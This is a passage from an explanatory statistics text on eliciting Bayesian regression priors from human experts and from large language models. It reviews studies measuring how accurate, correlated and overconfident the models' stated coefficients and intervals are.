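Cooke's classical model also averages the distributions, but gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions. According to Hanea and Nane, equal weights often do as well for best estimates, while performance-based weights are better for uncertainty. O'Hagan points out that the supporting studies score the experts on further test questions, since the answers to the questions of real interest rarely become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledge that other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions when trying to validate the model.

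Regression priors pose an extra problem for Cooke's method. The analyst could test a chemist by asking him for quantiles of yields from past runs he has not seen, but the prior also depends on how his opinions about different coefficients are related. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts who did better on single quantities tended to do worse on the dependence between them, so good test scores are weak evidence that an expert's correlations are right. Discussion does not solve this either, since O'Hagan considers it unreliable to fit a standard joint distribution to more than four or five related quantities.

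The statistician can also choose not to combine all the experts' opinions. Gill and Walker averaged opinions within each group but reported separate results for the judges, the left and the right. This suits a politically contested question, where readers may want to know whether the data would persuade each side.

### The objection that opinion has no place in science

Critics object that a scientific result should depend on the evidence and not on who happened to be interviewed. The example of the six runs gives this objection some support, since the answer moved from 5.87 to 7.04 when the same chemist stated a different uncertainty.

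Every analysis depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the factors, the form of the model and the data to collect. Gill and Walker argue that all statistical models are subjective, and that a Bayesian analysis at least states its prior information openly. A uniform prior is not neutral, because it can affect the results in small samples and does not really represent ignorance. For example, if every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the log-odds is far from uniform, with a 50% chance of lying between −1.1 and 1.1.

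O'Hagan accepts that elicited priors are subjective but maintains that elicitation can be scientific. In his view, objectivity remains the goal, and experts can approach it by basing judgements on evidence, following a procedure that limits known biases and keeping a record that others can examine. The SHELF forms, for example, list the experts' conflicts of interest and the reasons they gave, without attributing remarks to individuals.

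In their 2005 review, Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan defended elicitation on more practical grounds. They wrote that it brings statisticians closer to their clients and to people who know the subject, although sceptics think it cannot or should not be done. Another argument, from the bowel cancer study, is that a documented interview improves on what planners often do when they lack a number, which is to insert a guess without mentioning it. Nobody then knows who made the guess or how uncertain it was.

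These replies show that judgement is unavoidable, but not that every judgement belongs in the final result. An expert may have a stake in the answer, for example if his own process is under test, and even a careful interview would then record a biased opinion. The statistician can partly address this by reporting the estimate from the data separately. Anyone who distrusts the chemist can then use the 5.0 ± 2.0 from the six runs or combine it with a different prior. If there are no data, as with many of the quantities in the bowel cancer study, readers can only judge the choice of experts and how they were interviewed.

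## Language models in place of the expert

An elicitation interview can take an hour or more, and many projects have no expert to interview. Since 2024, several research groups have used a large language model such as ChatGPT instead. They describe the problem and list the factors in a prompt, and the model returns a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. The statistician uses these numbers to define the prior.

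Zou and Liu used a typical prompt. They addressed the model as an expert statistician who cannot see the data, and requested a normal prior and one sentence of reasoning for each coefficient. The outcome and all the factors have a standard deviation of about 1, so a coefficient of 0.3 means that the outcome rises by 0.3 standard deviations when the factor rises by one standard deviation. They did not ask how the coefficients are correlated, so the analyst has to treat the coefficients as independent or work out the correlations some other way.

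### First trials

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, used a language model to rephrase each human-written prompt into 100 versions. They elicited one normal distribution per coefficient from each version, and the prior is a weighted mixture of all 100. They tried GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 on one synthetic and five clinical data sets.

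One of the clinical data sets was private, so the models could not have seen it in training. It came from sensors in the homes of 78 people with dementia and covered 371 days for which a urine test had shown whether the person had a urinary tract infection. With a language model's prior, the regression needed about 15 labelled days to match its peak accuracy with a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1). It reached that accuracy 220 days earlier in the study than it did with the standard normal prior. Accuracy did not improve on heart disease data, where GPT-3.5-turbo returned a standard normal prior for many of the coefficients.

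An expert can also contribute to this process in words. When Capstick and colleagues added to the prompt that people with an infection wake more at night and use the bathroom more, the models' coefficients for those factors increased.

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model for priors on the effects of six risk factors for heart disease and eight influences on the strength of concrete. They asked each model for a "moderately" informative set and a wider, "weakly" informative set, with reasons and a weight for each. The moderately informative priors had the right direction for every factor, but their widths were often wrong. For heart disease, all three models gave the narrower set a weight of 60% or 65%, but Claude's and Gemini's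 wider sets agreed better with the data. For concrete, the narrower sets from those two models were better, while ChatGPT's were far too narrow.

In all three models' priors, age also had a much stronger effect on heart disease than it did in the data. One possible reason is that the regression included maximum heart rate, which falls with age, so the age coefficient reflected only the part of age's effect that heart rate did not explain. The priors hardly changed the predictions. The typical error for concrete strength was 10.49 megapascals without a prior and 10.47 with the best one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Riegler and colleagues expected this, because both data sets were large enough to outweigh any reasonable prior.

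In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025) chose a data set of only 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Eight had conventional radiotherapy and 20 had fewer, larger doses. The coefficient is the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and a ratio above 1 means patients on the larger doses died at a higher rate. The researchers had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each review the literature and propose an informative prior and a vague one.

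| Chatbot | Informative prior: median ratio and 95% interval | Reported posterior median | Posterior median that the prior implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 (0.85 to 2.77) | 2.74 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.10 (0.77 to 1.57) | 2.68 | 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 (0.89 to 1.28) | 2.71 | 1.1 |

The last column comes from the usual formula for combining a normal prior with data. With Grok's vague prior, which is almost flat, the posterior median was 2.76 and the 95% interval ran from 0.99 to 10.4. On the log scale, this is an estimate of 1.02 with a standard error of about 0.60. Grok's informative prior has a standard deviation of 0.093, so it should get about 40 times as much weight as the data and pull the ratio down to about 1.1.

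The reported posteriors look as if the informative priors never entered the calculation, so the choice of chatbot may still matter even though the posteriors agree closely. Evans and colleagues conclude that priors from chatbots are preferable to expert elicitation. An oncologist judged the priors sensible, but the study elicited no prior from an oncologist for comparison, so its main evidence is the time saved.

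### Comparison with better defaults

The only default prior that Capstick and colleagues tested against was a standard normal, which is easy to beat. In their November 2026 audit, Zou and Liu added stronger ones, including ridge regression and other priors centred on zero whose width comes from the data.

The audit tested two models, Anthropic's claude-opus-4-7 and Google's smaller gemini-3.1-flash-lite, mostly with three answers from each. For every problem, Zou and Liu elicited one prior with the real names of the factors and another with names like "feature_1" and no useful description. They drew 100 random training samples of each size and fitted every method to the same samples. They also assembled 1,434 house sales recorded in New York City in May and June 2026, after the models' training, to rule out memorized data. They elicited priors for these sales only from the smaller model.

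The table shows the typical prediction error with 20 observations.

| Data | Standard normal prior | Best prior centred on zero | Language model's prior | Change from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

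Zou and Liu count these results as one clear gain, two marginal ones and one loss. In the diabetes row, the language model's prior reduces the error by 13% compared with a standard normal prior, but by less than 1% compared with the best default.

Even the New York gain is modest. The outcome has a standard deviation of about 1, so an error of 1.011 is roughly what always predicting the average price would give. The advantage was 2.2% with 50 sales and gone with 100. The loss on the real California data comes from a few extreme test points. On test points within the range of the training data, the prior from claude-opus-4-7 had the smallest error.

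When the names were hidden, claude-opus-4-7 returned a standard normal prior every time, and the smaller model returned means at or near zero. The gain therefore comes from what the models associate with the names. Some of that gain could come from memory of similar data, so Zou and Liu also constructed three problems from known formulas, such as the formula for pressure drop in a pipe, without stating the formula in the prompt. The smaller model got the direction of every real effect right and gave irrelevant factors a mean of exactly zero, but its effect sizes were inaccurate.

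For the outside test, Zou and Liu fixed the rules for choosing data sets before retrieving any. The rules produced 18 problems, and they gave all 18 to the smaller model. With 20 observations, its priors reduced the error on six problems by 1.7% to 7.4% compared with the best default. They made little difference on eight and raised the error on four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used real data. The other two used synthetic data whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated, so they were not a fair test of anyone's knowledge.

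Zou and Liu also proposed a rule for deciding when to trust the model's means, based on their distance from a first estimate. The rule accepted the prior for an air quality problem in every sample, although that prior raised the error by 17.5%. A robust mixture of the model's prior and a vague one was safer, with an error at most 7.5% above that of the best strategy they compared, against as much as 13.9% for the rule.

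Outside knowledge should be especially useful when a regression has to predict for a different population from the one that supplied its data. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) studied this case in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*. For example, they trained on heart patients from one group of hospitals and tested on patients from another. They pulled the coefficients towards means given by a language model and used cross-validation to choose how strongly.

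This helped on four of five data sets, reducing the mean squared error by up to 7.9%, or about 4% on the scale of the table above. Control tests with shuffled factors or random signs showed that the benefit depended on the content of the priors. But on three of the data sets, predictions for the original population improved just as much, so the prior was mainly making up for scarce data. The choice of model and type of prior made more difference than the average benefit, and cross-validation could not reliably identify the best choice.

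### Twenty answers with the same error

A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times at little cost, but averaging the answers probably removes little of their error because the errors are so similar. Zou and Liu subtracted the coefficients fitted to the full data from each set of means the models gave, then correlated the resulting errors between sets. The average correlations were 0.92 to 0.99, whether the sets came from repeated answers, different companies' models or rephrased prompts.

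If each answer's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of K answers has an error variance of

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.95 between errors, averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error by only 2.4%, compared with 78% if the errors were independent. The audit found no improvement from averaging. For the diabetes data, the means were 0.72 away from the fitted coefficients with either one answer or twenty, and for the partly simulated California data, the distance was 1.15 with one answer and 1.16 with twenty.

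Multiplying the distributions makes the overconfidence worse, as it does with experts who share errors. For diabetes, the nominal 90% intervals contained 76% of the coefficients with one answer and 10% with twenty answers multiplied together. Capstick and colleagues' mixture avoids this false precision, but when Zou and Liu imitated it with 20 rephrased prompts, the means were no more accurate overall.

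A statistician can look for human experts with different experience, but models from different companies have presumably learned from much of the same text. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) estimates risks with a panel of language models and gives each member a different persona to try to create diversity. The audit did not test personas. It also included only one large model, so it is unclear how strongly the errors of two leading models would correlate.

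### Effects of one factor at a time

Much of the shared error in the audit arose because the models gave marginal effects instead of partial ones, a mistake that a person who knows only a plant's records can make too. On the partly simulated California data, the means from the two main models correlated at 0.96 and 0.98 with the slopes from one-factor regressions, but at only 0.74 and 0.78 with the coefficients from the full regression. The difference between the two kinds of effect accounted for 97% of the smaller model's squared error. Zou and Liu are confident of this explanation only where the factors are strongly correlated, as they are in the California data. In another test, they chose the true coefficients at random, and the models still shared their errors for some other reason.

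Zou and Liu gave the smaller model the full table of correlations between the factors and told it to hold the other factors fixed, but this barely helped. On the real California data, the share of the squared error due to marginal effects fell from 98% to 96%.

In principle, a statistician can convert marginal effects into partial ones. For two standardized factors with correlation r and marginal slopes m₁ and m₂, the partial effect of the first is

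β₁ = (m₁ − r × m₂) ÷ (1 − r²)

However, the conversion magnifies small errors. If r is 0.9 and the slopes are 0.50 and 0.40, β₁ is 0.74, but it drops to 0.47 if the first slope is 0.45. The models' estimates are too coarse for this, since 98% of the means in the audit were multiples of 0.05. When Zou and Liu converted the means using the correlations in the full data, predictions got worse on all four main benchmarks.

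A marginal effect can still be useful for prediction. Marginal slopes estimated from 20 observations gave prediction errors 7% to 13% larger than the models' means did. The main danger is reading the posterior for a single coefficient as the effect of changing its factor alone.

### How often the stated intervals are right

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5%. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

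The intervals were too narrow, and the answers to questions from a US health survey also tended to be too low. The median answer was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. In a small additional experiment, access to web search made the answers worse overall.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that language models' nominal 99% intervals for rough numerical estimates contained the truth 65% of the time on average. Alpert and Raiffa's untrained business students had a similar result, with 98% intervals that contained the truth 61% of the time. The models in Hobor and colleagues' study did worse, but the questions were different, so the comparison with people is only approximate.

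Coverage varies more for intervals on regression coefficients. In the audit, the share of coefficients inside the stated 95% intervals ranged from 10% to 100% across problems and models. Over four problems with 34 coefficients in total, the intervals from claude-opus-4-7 contained 25 and those from gemini-3.1-flash-lite contained 17. These counts are slightly uncertain because the "true" coefficients for real data are estimates.

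Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence with conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the questions, measured the size of the errors relative to the stated widths, and widened the intervals for the remaining questions accordingly. This requires similar questions with known answers, like the test questions in Cooke's method for human experts. A laboratory studying a new process has no such known coefficients, so Zou and Liu recommend setting the width from the data or using the robust mixture.

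Another option, used by Langseth and colleagues, is to ask a model for the coefficients many times and use the spread of its answers as the prior's width. But if the answers share nearly all their error, their spread is a poor measure of how far they are from the truth. Cross-validation can correct the overall width, but not the relative widths for individual coefficients.

### Asking for predictions instead

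These regression studies mostly elicit coefficients directly, which statisticians have long advised against with people. One reason for that advice applies less to language models, which are familiar with coefficients. The three models in Riegler and colleagues' trial all converted known effects into log-odds correctly. But predictive questions set several factors at once, which might still help with the confusion between marginal and partial effects.

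No 2026 study appears to have built a regression prior by asking a language model the predictive questions used with people. Capstick and colleagues came closest, in a side experiment. They told GPT-3.5-turbo to behave like a linear model and predict outcomes at 25 random design points. They then fitted a line to its answers, much as the 1980 method does with an expert's medians. Doing this five times for each of the 100 prompts gave a distribution for each coefficient.

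The resulting priors differed from those the same model gave when asked directly, and many were centred near zero. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model could not use its background knowledge when making predictions. The choice of design points may also have contributed. Each factor took a random value within five standard deviations of its average, independently of the others, so about 60% of the values were more than two standard deviations from the average. Few experts could say much about a patient whose age, blood pressure and cholesterol were all that extreme.

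In 2024, Henry Gouk and Boyan Gao instead had a language model invent both the factor settings and the outcomes, then added these invented cases to the real data, like the "prior observations" of Bedrick and colleagues. Capstick and colleagues report better results from asking the model for the coefficients, and warn that on public data sets the invented cases may be partly memorized.

Neither experiment included the features that make predictive questions work for people, such as realistic conditions, a separate question about repeated runs and a chance to revise answers after seeing what they imply. A closer test would interview a current model in the same way as the fluoride chemist.
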